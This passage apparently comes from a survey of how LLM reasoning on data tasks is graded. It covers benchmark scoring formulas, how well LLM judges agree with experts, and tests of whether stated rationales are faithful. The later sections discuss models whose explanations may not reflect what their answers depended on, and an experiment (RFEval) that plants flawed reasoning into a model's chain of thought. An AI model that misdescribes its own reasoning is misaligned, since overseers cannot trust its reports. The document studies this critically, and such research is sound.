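DAComp assesses six dimensions. The rubric covers completeness, accuracy and insightfulness, which make up 14%, 66% and 20% of it. For readability, analytical depth and visualization, the judge instead compares the report with five baseline reports, which Lei and colleagues made by combining the outputs of several language models. The judge's verdicts on whether the report is better, the same or worse give a score of

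max(0, better − worse) / (better + same + worse)

If a report is better than three baselines, the same as one and worse than one, its score is (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. Other results are less intuitive:

| Better | Same | Worse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A report that matches all five baselines gets the same score as one that loses to all five. The formula therefore distinguishes only among reports that beat the baselines. The scores also depend on how good the baselines are, so a 0.4 here is not comparable with a 0.4 on the rubric.

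The final score is nevertheless a weighted average, with 60% from the rubric and 40% from the comparison. A report that scores 0.5 on the rubric and 0.4 on the comparison gets 0.46. Accuracy is 66% of the rubric, so it makes up about 40% of the final score, the same as readability, depth and visualization together.

These are the results for four models, as percentages:

| Model | Completeness | Accuracy | Insightfulness | Readability | Depth | Visualization | Final score |
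|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.2 | 43.8 | 56.9 | 43.6 | 76.8 | 27.4 | 50.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 52.3 | 33.6 | 46.8 | 62.2 | 63.8 | 14.4 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.4 | 30.3 | 41.5 | 51.6 | 35.8 | 13.4 | 34.7 |
| o3 | 40.7 | 29.5 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 23.8 | 7.3 | 28.2 |

All four models score higher for completeness than for accuracy, so they attempt more of the required analysis than they get right. *ExpertLongBench* (2025), which grades long responses to expert-level tasks using checklists validated by experts, similarly found that models could address the required aspects but often did so inaccurately. A rubric that only checks whether a response addresses each topic would miss these errors.

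The comparison can also have a large effect on the final score. Kimi-K2 is only 3.3 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on accuracy but 7.2 points ahead overall. If the three compared dimensions count equally, they account for about two-thirds of the overall gap. Lei and colleagues tested other weights on five models. The ranking stayed the same with rubric weights from 50% to 90%, but the gaps changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.1 in that test fell from 5.5 points at a rubric weight of 60% to 1.3 points at 90%.

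### Grading against the data or against a reference text

DAComp's judge relies on figures that experts calculated in advance, but a judge can also work directly from the data. *TSQueryBench* (Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gave LLM judges a time series, a question about it and an explanation to grade, with no reference text. The rubric covers whether the explanation describes the pattern correctly, gets the numbers right, answers the question, is coherent and avoids unsupported claims. The judge combines these into one label: 0 for incorrect, 1 for partially correct with numerical inaccuracies, or 2 for fully correct.

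A single label doesn't show which criterion an explanation failed. The definition of the label 1 also doesn't clearly cover reasoning like the units rationale, which gets every number right but draws the wrong inference.

To test the judges, Sivalingam and colleagues generated 500 artificial series with known features, such as a spike or a change in the average. A program wrote three explanations of each series. One was correct, one had altered numbers, and one was wrong in a plausible way, for instance by putting an event at the wrong time. Six models then wrote their own explanations, which a human annotator graded. The models also picked the best of the three prepared explanations and labelled prepared explanations one at a time.

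| Model | Writes a correct explanation | Picks the correct one of three | Labels a single explanation correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models are much more reliable at evaluating explanations than at writing them. The comparison favours evaluation, though, because random guessing would be right a third of the time in the last two columns and almost never in the first. After the usual correction for guessing, the last column's scores are 58% for Qwen3-8B, about 50% for Gemma 4, 34% for DeepSeek V3.2 and about 20% for Gemma 3. These four models still score higher at evaluating than at writing, although the difference is small for DeepSeek. Claude 3 Haiku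 falls to about 2%, and Llama 3.1 does worse than chance. The conclusion therefore holds for four of the six models when they grade one explanation at a time.

Scores for writing also depend on the form the rubric favours. On questions about a change in the average, Qwen3-8B scored 88% and no other model scored more than 8%. Sivalingam and colleagues attribute such differences to whether the structure of an explanation matches the rubric. Some of the other models may have understood the change but left out a detail the rubric required.

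Grading against the raw data requires no reference text, but the judge has to be able to read the data. When the same six models had to list every anomaly in a series, the best model gave the right number of anomalies for only 45% of the series.

*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) grades reasoning about forecasts against reference reasoning. It covers ten datasets, including electricity use, taxi trips and share prices. The judge gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of four dimensions: domain relevance, forecasting correctness, event relevance, and whether the forecast fits the stated logic.

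Ahamed and colleagues used a group of AI agents to write the reference reasoning. The agents searched for relevant events, wrote several candidate rationales and made a forecast from each one. The researchers kept a candidate only if another agent gave it at least 4 out of 5 for consistency and its forecast beat one that simply repeated the previous cycle. This filter rejected 83.9% of 103,660 candidates.

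The filter is strict, but it selects reasoning partly by its outcome. A rationale that gives the wrong cause for a price rise could pass if the price did rise. Some references may therefore have the same flaw the benchmark is meant to detect in models' answers.

The agents also knew which events took place during the forecast period, while the tested models did not, and this could have unfairly lowered the models' marks. When Ahamed and colleagues gave models the same information in 100 cases, the average mark rose only from 3.08 to 3.11, so the difference in information explains little of the models' low marks.

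### Separate marks for reasoning and answers

Forecasts raise another problem for rubrics, because sensible reasoning can lead to a bad prediction and vice versa. *TopBench* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for reasoning and predictions. Its 779 questions require a model to predict values from past records. For example, a 51-year-old man gives his region and body mass index and asks what his insurance bill is likely to be.

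For numerical predictions, accuracy allows for both a single figure and a range:

accuracy = (0.6 × point score + 0.4 × overlap) × width penalty

The point score is 1 minus the error as a share of the full range of values in the data. The overlap compares the model's range with a range one standard deviation wide, centred on the true value. It is the length the two ranges share, divided by the total length they cover. The penalty applies only if the model's range is more than twice as wide as the one around the true value, so a model can't score well by predicting a very wide range.

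Suppose the true bill is 10,000, bills in the data span 50,000, and their standard deviation is 10,000. The range around the true value is 5,000 to 15,000. A model predicts 15,000, with a range of 10,000 to 20,000. Its point score is 1 − 5,000/50,000 = 0.9, and the overlap between the two ranges is 5,000/15,000 = 0.33. Its accuracy is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.67.

An LLM judge also gives the reasoning a logic score from 0 to 5, which Ji and colleagues convert to a scale from 0 to 1. The judge takes off marks for faults such as self-contradiction, circular reasoning and treating an irrelevant ID number as a cause.

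The two scores differ most on questions about the effect of a change, such as whether moving to another region would lower the bill. These are GPT-5.2's results:

| | Accuracy | Direction of the effect | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text only | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Writing and running code | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Running code more than doubled accuracy but barely changed the logic score. Logic scores also differed little among five of the eight models that worked in text only, staying between 0.72 and 0.78 on the three kinds of question while accuracy ranged from 0.18 to 0.65.

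One explanation is that the models reason coherently but can't make precise predictions without a proper statistical model. But Ji and colleagues also found that models often stated a conclusion without the estimates needed to support it, and so scored zero for accuracy. If such responses still got high marks for logic, the logic score mainly reflects whether a response avoids certain fallacies rather than whether it gives evidence. The judge's prompt for numerical predictions includes the true answer and a description of the dataset but not the table itself, so the judge can't check whether a pattern cited by the model exists.

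A rubric can assess more of the reasoning by covering how the model obtained its data. Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?*, tested models on 243 tasks about US electricity markets, such as finding average prices or estimating a battery's revenue. Three LLM judges received the correct answer and a full record of the model's actions, and the median of their marks became the score.

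Akinpelu and colleagues score accuracy, approach and source validity, and don't combine the three scores. Accuracy, from 0 to 1, measures either how close the answer is to the correct figure or what share of up to five expected facts it contains. Approach, from 1 to 5, measures whether the model chose suitable tools and worked as a professional analyst would, so a model that invents its data loses marks even if it happens to reach the right number. Source validity, also from 1 to 5, measures whether the sources are real and appropriate. A different model leads on each score.

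| Model | Accuracy | Approach | Source validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.62 | 3.74 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 | 3.69 | 4.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 3.94 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.38 | 3.39 | 3.11 |

A paired test shows why separate scores are useful. Akinpelu and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 61 questions, one that names the source to use and one that doesn't. Naming the source raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's source validity from 1.84 to 3.88, but its accuracy went from 0.71 to 0.69. The model had mainly become better at showing where its data came from, but a combined score would have suggested that it had become better at the task.

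Scores on different scales are easy to misread when compared. Akinpelu and colleagues divide GPT-5-mini's approach score of 3.39 by the maximum of 5 to get 68%, and compare this with the highest accuracy of any model, 62%. They conclude that models are better at planning an analysis than at carrying it out. But the lowest possible approach score is 1, so their method would give even the worst response 20%. If a score of 1 counts as 0%, GPT-5-mini gets (3.39 − 1)/4, or 60%, which is below 62%. The conclusion may still be right, since GPT-5-mini's own accuracy is only 38%, but 60% for approach and 60% for accuracy don't represent the same level of performance.

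### Criteria that reward style

A criterion can be worded so that a response earns marks for how it sounds. DAComp's comparison prompt gives credit under readability for Markdown formatting and for bold or italic text that highlights key points, which is reasonable because readability is about presentation. The criteria for analytical depth are more doubtful. The judge can add or subtract up to 4 points for how many perspectives a report considers, but only 3 for clear conclusions, sound causal reasoning and sufficient evidence combined. The prompt doesn't instruct the judge to check the figures, so a wide-ranging report with wrong numbers could still score well. GPT-5's reports scored 76.8 for depth but only 43.8 for accuracy.

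The top mark on TFRBench's scale for domain relevance requires deep expertise and precise jargon. A grader can easily recognise jargon without knowing whether the claims made with it are true.

In the test on Apple's share price, models had to predict upcoming events before making their forecasts. The results suggest that this dimension is a weak indicator of forecast quality.

| Model | Domain relevance | Forecasting correctness |
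|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.99 | 2.56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.00 | 3.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.00 | 2.52 |

All three models scored almost perfectly on domain relevance, so that criterion doesn't distinguish between them. In a separate check, three human experts graded 20 samples, some from the reference set and some that the filter had rejected. The reference samples scored 1.16 points higher on forecasting correctness but only 0.59 points higher on domain relevance.

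A better criterion would reward expertise only where it leads to a claim that a grader can check. For example:

- **1 mark:** The rationale names a pattern or event that affects this kind of data, and the grader can find it in the series or in a cited source.
- **1 mark:** It states when the pattern or event will affect the values and in which direction.
- **1 mark:** The forecast moves in that direction at that time.
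- Technical vocabulary earns no marks by itself.

Suppose two models forecast a city's electricity use. The first writes, "The load profile exhibits pronounced intra-week cyclicality, with resilient baseload dynamics." The second writes, "Use fell every weekend in the series, so I expect it to fall again on Saturday." The first explanation sounds more expert and would probably score higher on a criterion that rewards jargon. Under the new criterion, it gets at most 1 mark, for identifying a weekly pattern that the grader can find in the series. It can't get more because it doesn't specify when use will rise or fall. The second explanation gets all 3 marks if use did fall every weekend and the model's forecast is lower for Saturday.

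## How well do graders agree with experts?

When a language model grades answers against a rubric, researchers usually compare its marks with those of human experts and treat high agreement as a reason to trust the model. The strength of this evidence depends on what the experts did and how the researchers measured agreement.

### Three uses of experts

An expert can write a reference solution, rate responses one at a time, or choose between two responses without knowing who wrote them.

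Once an expert has written a reference solution, graders can use it to check any number of rationales. If a rationale for the revenue question has a different total, graders know where to look for the mistake. But a valid rationale may use another method, such as comparing the regions month by month, so a mismatch doesn't prove the reasoning wrong. If the reference is wrong, as many text-to-SQL references are, graders will mark down correct work.

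Rating is the most direct way to assess inference validity, because the expert follows the model's own argument, even if it uses a method nobody anticipated. A careful expert would fail the rationale about units even though all its numbers are right. But experts apply different standards, and some are lenient. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had machine-learning researchers grade AI-written research plans against rubrics. The researchers generally gave credit for any requirement that a plan addressed, even imperfectly.

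Graders who choose between two responses don't need a common scale, and hiding who wrote each response keeps them from favouring people or machines. If one response is an expert's own work, the result also shows how close the model comes to a professional standard. But the result is only relative, so one rationale can still win when both compare units. The expert also judges everything at once, so a win may owe more to clear writing than to sound reasoning.

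Whichever task the experts do, they see only what the model wrote, so their verdicts can't establish that a rationale is faithful.

### Blind choice in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, including accountants, financial analysts and nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of the tasks, other people from the same occupation read the request and its files, then ranked unlabelled deliverables and explained their choices. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables to be at least as good as the professional's, the best result of any model tested. Newer models have passed 50%.

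These results only partly reflect reasoning, because the graders also considered structure, style and appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Its win rate rose by 5 points when Patwardhan and colleagues added a long prompt, mostly about layout and file formats, and had it pick the best of four attempts.

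The results by file type have the same limitation. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every type, including spreadsheets, except plain text, and Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to its visual and aesthetic abilities. A win on a spreadsheet task is therefore weak evidence that the calculations were better. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

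Two professionals who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, with a tie counting as half agreement with a win or a loss. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the professionals 66% of the time. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes this grader as not yet reliable enough to replace experts.

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, reports results on its own version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA v2. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses the original tasks but replaces the professionals with an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. As a check, it compares this judge with two other models. The models agreed with one another 72.3% to 77.2% of the time, slightly more often than the professionals did, but this doesn't show whether a professional would have reached the same verdicts.

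### Agreement and chance

Percentages like these can make graders look more reliable than they are. Suppose two graders each pass or fail the same 100 rationales.

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader passes** | 80 | 10 |
| **First grader fails** | 5 | 5 |

The two graders agree on 85 of the 100 rationales. But the second grader passes 85 rationales, so a program that passed every rationale would agree with the second grader just as often.

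Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is how often two graders would agree if they kept their own pass rates but assigned the passes at random. The first grader passes 90% and the second 85%, so they would both pass a rationale 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time and both fail it 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of the time, which makes *p*ₑ 0.78. With observed agreement of 0.85, kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is the score of the program that passes everything.

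Kappa depends heavily on how common failures are. If the graders had both passed 45 rationales and both failed 40, with the same 15 disagreements, they would still agree 85% of the time, but kappa would be 0.70. This makes kappas hard to compare between benchmarks with very different pass rates, so researchers should publish the four counts as well. In the table, both graders failed only 5 of the 20 rationales that at least one of them failed, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for the rare bad rationale behind a correct answer.

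Chance also affects GDPval's agreement rates. GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%, and two graders who each preferred its work at random one time in eight would agree 78% of the time. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, random graders would agree only about half the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for weaker models, which they explain by saying that those models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. They may be right, but lopsided results would raise agreement anyway.

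### Agreement on data analysis

*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model grader agreed with human graders on open-ended data analysis. The benchmark includes 30 problems from modelling competitions, most of which require a model to clean data, choose a method, run it and write a report. Two systems using DeepSeek-V3, MathModelAgent and LLM-MM-Agent, wrote the reports. Gemini 3 Pro and graduate-level volunteers then scored them on seven criteria.

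Zhu and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea to more than two graders by averaging agreement over every pair.

| Criterion | MathModelAgent's reports | LLM-MM-Agent's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.465 | 0.535 |
| Modelling groundedness | 0.698 | 0.652 |
| Data groundedness | 0.579 | 0.688 |
| Analysis groundedness | 0.542 | 0.319 |
| Innovativeness | 0.228 | 0.359 |
| Practicality and scientific validity | 0.092 | 0.520 |
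| Interpretation and bias | 0.284 | 0.489 |
| **Average** | **0.413** | **0.509** |

Data groundedness, which is how well a report uses the data, has one of the two highest kappas for each system. The graders agreed less on analysis groundedness, which is the depth of the analytical reasoning and is closer to inference validity.

The kappa of 0.092 for practicality probably understates agreement between the judge and the volunteers. The judge gave MathModelAgent's reports an average of 91 out of 100 on this criterion, and the volunteers gave them 87. When most reports score near the top, chance agreement is high, and a few differences can bring kappa close to zero. MathModelAgent's overall averages were also close, at 61.9 from the judge and 61.2 from the volunteers. Close averages can overstate agreement, because graders can have the same average and still disagree about which reports are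 good.

The results also depend on how Zhu and colleagues calculated kappa. They sorted scores into 12 bands, and kappa counts scores in neighbouring bands as a complete disagreement. With other numbers of bands, from 8 to 16, the average kappa for MathModelAgent ranges from about 0.35 to 0.48. The formula also covers all six pairs among four graders, three people and the judge, so half of the pairs consist of two people. The judge could therefore agree with people less than they agree with one another, even with a kappa of 0.5.

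The choice of judge mattered more than any of this. On the same reports, average agreement was 0.509 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.249 for GPT-5 and 0.193 for Grok-4. A researcher who picked a strong model as judge without checking it against people could have ended up with half the agreement. Zhu and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Pro because it did best in this comparison, so its score may be slightly inflated.

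### When judges agree with experts more than experts agree with one another

The best evidence involving professional graders comes from research reports rather than questions about tables. For *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,040 reports that AI products wrote in response to investors' questions, such as which of two companies is the better investment. Language models proposed thousands of yes/no criteria for these reports. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years of experience, then applied a sample of the criteria, giving 4,052 verdicts each. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) did the same.

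| Pair of graders | Average raw agreement | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two analysts | 81.1% | 0.622 |
| An analyst and an LLM judge | 84.8% | 0.694 |

Luan and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can replace experts for screening large numbers of criteria. A simple model shows how the judges could also be more accurate than the analysts. Suppose every criterion has a correct verdict, each analyst reaches it 90% of the time, and mistakes are independent. Two analysts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A judge that is right 94% of the time would agree with each analyst 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1 = 85% of the time. Both figures are close to the observed agreement rates.

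But the calculation works equally well if "correct verdict" means "the verdict that analysts usually give". If a report supports a claim about profits with a figure from the wrong year, and analysts and judges both tend to accept it, their shared mistake raises agreement. The results show that the judges' verdicts are close to the analysts' usual ones, perhaps because the judges make fewer careless slips, but not that the usual verdicts are right.

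The judges' prompt contained the question, the report and the criterion, but no source data, so the judges could not check a report's figures against company accounts. Luan and colleagues call their final criteria "gold", by which they mean reproducible and informative, not independently proven correct.

### Telling the judge what an expert would look for

In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) also studied research reports and tested what makes a judge agree with experts. They first asked five LLM judges for an overall assessment, then added more detailed instructions in stages. They compared the judges' scores for 45 reports with ratings from two experts in each report's subject.

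| What the judges received | Correlation with experts | Pairwise agreement with experts | Agreement among the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an overall assessment | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Plus broad dimensions of quality | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Plus 101 detailed rubric items | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Plus expert guidance for each task | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| *Two experts compared with each other* | *0.81* | *0.79* | |

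The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

Adding the detailed rubric items lowered the correlation with experts from 0.66 to 0.64. The items didn't appear to help, but the drop is too small compared with the differences among the five judges to say confidently that they did harm. Expert guidance then raised the correlation to 0.73 and made the judges more consistent with one another.

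Every task used the same rubric but had its own guidance. Han and colleagues adapted the tasks from difficult exam questions. For each one, an expert used the question's answer and explanation to list what a good report should contain, and a second expert reviewed the list. Like a task-specific rubric criterion, such guidance can help a judge catch a mistake that a general item might miss, such as comparing units instead of revenue.

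Some of the improvement was to be expected, because the judges received guidance containing experts' views before being tested on their agreement with experts. If the guidance contained a mistake that the raters shared, following it would also raise the correlation.

In agreement with experts, the fully instructed judges score lower than the experts themselves on correlation (0.73 against 0.81) but higher on pairwise agreement (0.84 against 0.79). Correlation also ignores overall leniency. A judge that gave every report two points more than an expert did would correlate perfectly with that expert without ever giving the same score. This leniency would not affect how models rank, but it could change whether a rationale passes.

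Agreement tends to be higher when the criterion is simple. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ask only whether a report covers a particular relationship between two things, such as a person and an institution. Their judge matched human labels with an average F1 score of 0.893 across the possible verdicts. Checking whether a report contains this information is much easier than judging whether an inference is valid.

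### When experts disagree or are wrong

Even experienced professionals often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and in 23% of the new ratings, the experts judged GPT-5's work to be better.

How to resolve a disagreement between experts depends on its cause. If the criterion is vague, its author should rewrite it and have the experts grade again. If one expert has misread a number, checking the table settles the disagreement, which is an advantage of structured data. Sometimes both experts are right, for example if they assign refunds to different months and the question doesn't specify which to use. The benchmark should then accept both methods, because requiring one would mark a reasonable answer wrong.

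A majority vote helps with careless mistakes. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. In Luan and colleagues' study, kappa was 0.81 between the analysts' majority verdicts and the judges' majority verdicts, compared with 0.694 between an individual analyst and an individual judge. Voting doesn't help if the experts all make the same mistake. Researchers can look for such mistakes by slipping in some rationales with a known flaw, such as the one about units, and counting how many the experts catch.

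Another option is to discard the criteria on which graders disagree. Luan and colleagues kept a criterion only if all three judges agreed on it for all ten reports on a question, which eliminated 74% of their 14,450 criteria. This makes the scores more reproducible but can change what they measure. When the same judge graded reports three times, its verdict changed on 10.0% of the criteria about insight and 6.9% of those about following instructions. Requiring unanimity will therefore tend to remove criteria that call for interpretation, which are often the ones about reasoning.

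Experts can disagree about individual items and still give a clear overall result. Goel and colleagues had three experts compare two research plans for each of 100 goals, one written by a model before special training and one after. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of judgements, with a margin of 5.3 points. They were unanimous on only 33 goals, 31 of them in favour of the trained model. If each expert had had a 70% chance of choosing that model, regardless of the plans, they would have been unanimous on about 37. Tied scores may explain the shortfall, but the experts seem to have agreed little about which plans were better. A panel of LLM judges had a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' consensus. Grades like these can show which of two models writes better plans on average, but they are unreliable for judging any single plan.

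### How many rationales to grade

Suppose experts grade 100 rationales from each of two models and pass 70% of the first model's and 60% of the second's. If the models answered separate random samples of questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.131

The difference is therefore 10 points, give or take about 13, so the first model could be anywhere from 23 points better to 3 points worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, the experts would have to grade about 350 rationales per model. For a difference between 65% and 60%, they would need nearly 1,500.

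Giving both models the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise, because a hard question affects both. If only the first model passes on 15 of the 100 questions and only the second passes on 5, the difference is still 10 points, but the margin of error falls to about 8.5 points.

An unreliable grader makes real differences between models look smaller. Suppose an LLM judge passes 90% of sound rationales and 20% of unsound ones. If 70% of one model's rationales are sound and 60% of the other's, the judge passes 69% and 62%. The 10-point difference shrinks to 7, and detecting it on separate samples takes about 720 rationales per model, twice as many as with a perfect grader. If the judge is also more lenient towards one model's style, grading more rationales won't remove that bias.

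Grading the same response again adds less information than grading a new question. For each of GDPval's 220 tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues took three responses from each model and had three people grade each response, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. If all the comparisons were independent, the margin of error on Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would be about 2.2 points. If the nine comparisons for each task always gave the same result, it would be 6.6 points, the same as with one comparison per task. The true margin for similar tasks is between the two.

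The same problem can make a small experiment look conclusive. Zhu and colleagues wanted to show that their judge could distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. They had both models attempt three tasks, averaged the scores on each of the seven criteria, and reported a significance test with *p* = 0.016. That is the lowest *p*-value the test can give for seven pairs of scores, and it occurs whenever one model leads on all seven. But the seven averages come from the same three tasks, so a model that happened to do well on those tasks would probably lead on most of the criteria.

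## Does the stated reasoning show what the answer depended on?

Experts, rubrics and step verifiers can show that a rationale is sound, but not that it is faithful, because the model may have reached its answer another way and then written a rationale to fit it.

Training can give models practice in justifying answers that are already settled. *TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about time series and to forecast them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the rationales for the forecasting examples while it could see the future values, which it was told not to quote. A later training stage used questions and rewarded the model only for a correct final answer, so it did not directly encourage rationales that matched how the model reached its answers.

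Even a faithful rationale leaves a lot out. Zhou and colleagues describe research that found language models locate a table cell partly by counting the separators between cells. Few readers would want that detail in a rationale. They are more likely to want to know which data the answer depended on, and a tester can check that without looking inside the model.

Tables are well suited to such checks. If a tester deletes a fact from a news article, other sentences may still hint at it. In a table, each named column holds one kind of information, so the tester can remove or change that column in thousands of records and leave everything else alone. If a model attributes its loan decisions to income, but deleting the income column changes none of them, the explanation is suspect.

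### Two rankings of the same features

Li, Xu and Li (2025) turned this idea into a benchmark called STaDS in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*. It uses 15 datasets on subjects such as income, credit risk, heart disease and iris species. Each row describes one case using 4 to 25 features, and the model has to predict a label, such as whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The prompt assigns the model a profession, such as clinical oncologist, and explains what each feature means. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and seven open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

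The test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. The model predicts the labels using all the features.
2. It ranks the features from most to least important.
3. The researchers remove one feature from every row, have the model predict again, and repeat this for each feature.
4. They rank the features by how much accuracy fell without them, and compare this ranking with the model's own.

The loss for feature *j* is

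Δⱼ = accuracy with all features − accuracy without feature *j*

Spearman's correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. For *m* features without ties, where *r*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the positions of feature *i* in the two rankings, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ(*r*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

It equals 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Unrelated rankings average 0.

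Suppose a model predicts loan defaults from four features with 80% accuracy.

| Feature | Model's ranking | Accuracy without it | Loss | Ranking by loss | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 68% | 12 points | 2 | 1 |
| Debt | 2 | 74% | 6 points | 3 | 1 |
| Age | 3 | 78% | 2 points | 4 | 1 |
| Postcode | 4 | 60% | 20 points | 1 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 12)/(4 × 15) = −0.2. Income, debt and age are in the same order in both rankings, which differ only in where postcode falls. The model ranked postcode last, but its accuracy depended on postcode most. A bank would want to know this, because a postcode can stand in for an applicant's ethnicity.

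Li and colleagues found that accurate models often had low correlations. For example, GPT-4.1-mini had an accuracy of 73.2% on breast cancer data but a correlation of 0.22. Mistral-7B's correlation on an income dataset was −0.54.

They also ranked the features a third way, by how much each one reveals about the label in the data, independent of any model. The table shows their published correlations for the two commercial models, averaged across the 15 datasets.

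| Model | Model's ranking and loss of accuracy | Model's ranking and association in the data | Loss of accuracy and association in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.07 | 0.43 | −0.11 |

Both models' rankings are much closer to the statistics of the data than to the models' own behaviour. Li and colleagues conclude that language models "explain like statisticians" but rarely rely on the features they name.

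### What the correlations can and can't show

The wording of the prompt weakens that conclusion. It tells the model to list the features that influence the target "according to your general understanding of the dataset", and it includes rows with their correct labels. It never asks which features the model used for its own predictions. A model that ranks features by the statistics of the data has therefore answered the question well and has not misreported its reasoning. A fairer prompt would show the model its own predictions and ask what they depended on.

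Many of the correlations are also too uncertain to interpret. Li and colleagues report 132, and only 16 are statistically significant at the 5% level. Six of those 16 are negative. Chance alone would produce six or seven significant results. Three of the 16 are perfect correlations (1 or −1) from models that ranked only three features. Three features have just six possible orders, so a perfect match happens by chance one time in six.

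The same problem affects the study's best example of a faithful model, Gemini-2.5-Pro on the iris data. The model was accurate and had a correlation of 0.8, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of genuine understanding. But the iris data has only four features, and two random orders of four features correlate at 0.8 or higher one time in six.

The breast cancer result is no more conclusive. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy of 73.2% corresponds to 41 correct predictions for 56 patients, one more than Gemma-1B got by giving every patient the same label. This is barely evidence that GPT-4.1-mini was accurate. The correlation of 0.22 has a *p*-value of 0.58, so it is compatible with no relationship between the rankings or with quite a strong one. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1-mini was accurate for the wrong reasons.

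If removing any feature makes almost no difference, the ranking of features by loss is mostly noise. On a dataset about car quality, the losses for four of the models had a standard deviation that rounds to zero, yet those models' correlations ranged from −1.00 to 0.54.

Ranking features by how much accuracy falls when each is removed can also miss features that a model uses. If a feature is misleading, accuracy may rise without it, which puts it last in the ranking. Removing a feature may also correct about as many answers as it spoils, so accuracy barely changes, as happened when Chen and colleagues tested TimeOmni-VL on pattern recognition without the series. Counting how many answers change would avoid both problems.

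Correlated columns are harder to test. If a table lists both annual income and monthly salary, removing either one may not change the answer, because the other is still there. Removing both would reveal the dependence. Li and colleagues mention that testers can remove groups of features, but someone has to decide which features belong together.

None of this shows that the models' explanations were faithful. The average correlations of 0.07 and 0.17 are too low to justify trusting a feature ranking as a guide to what a model uses. But the study doesn't establish how often models misdescribe their own decisions.

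### Planting an error in the reasoning

Another approach is to change the reasoning while keeping the data the same. If the written reasoning determines the answer, a different argument should lead to a different answer. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested this on 12 open reasoning models using 7,186 problems. In 939 of these, the model must judge whether a table from a scientific paper supports a claim.

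For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as though that model had written it, and let the model continue. They compared the result with the model's normal response, counting only cases where the planted argument supported a different answer from the model's original one.

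A response passes if it meets three conditions:

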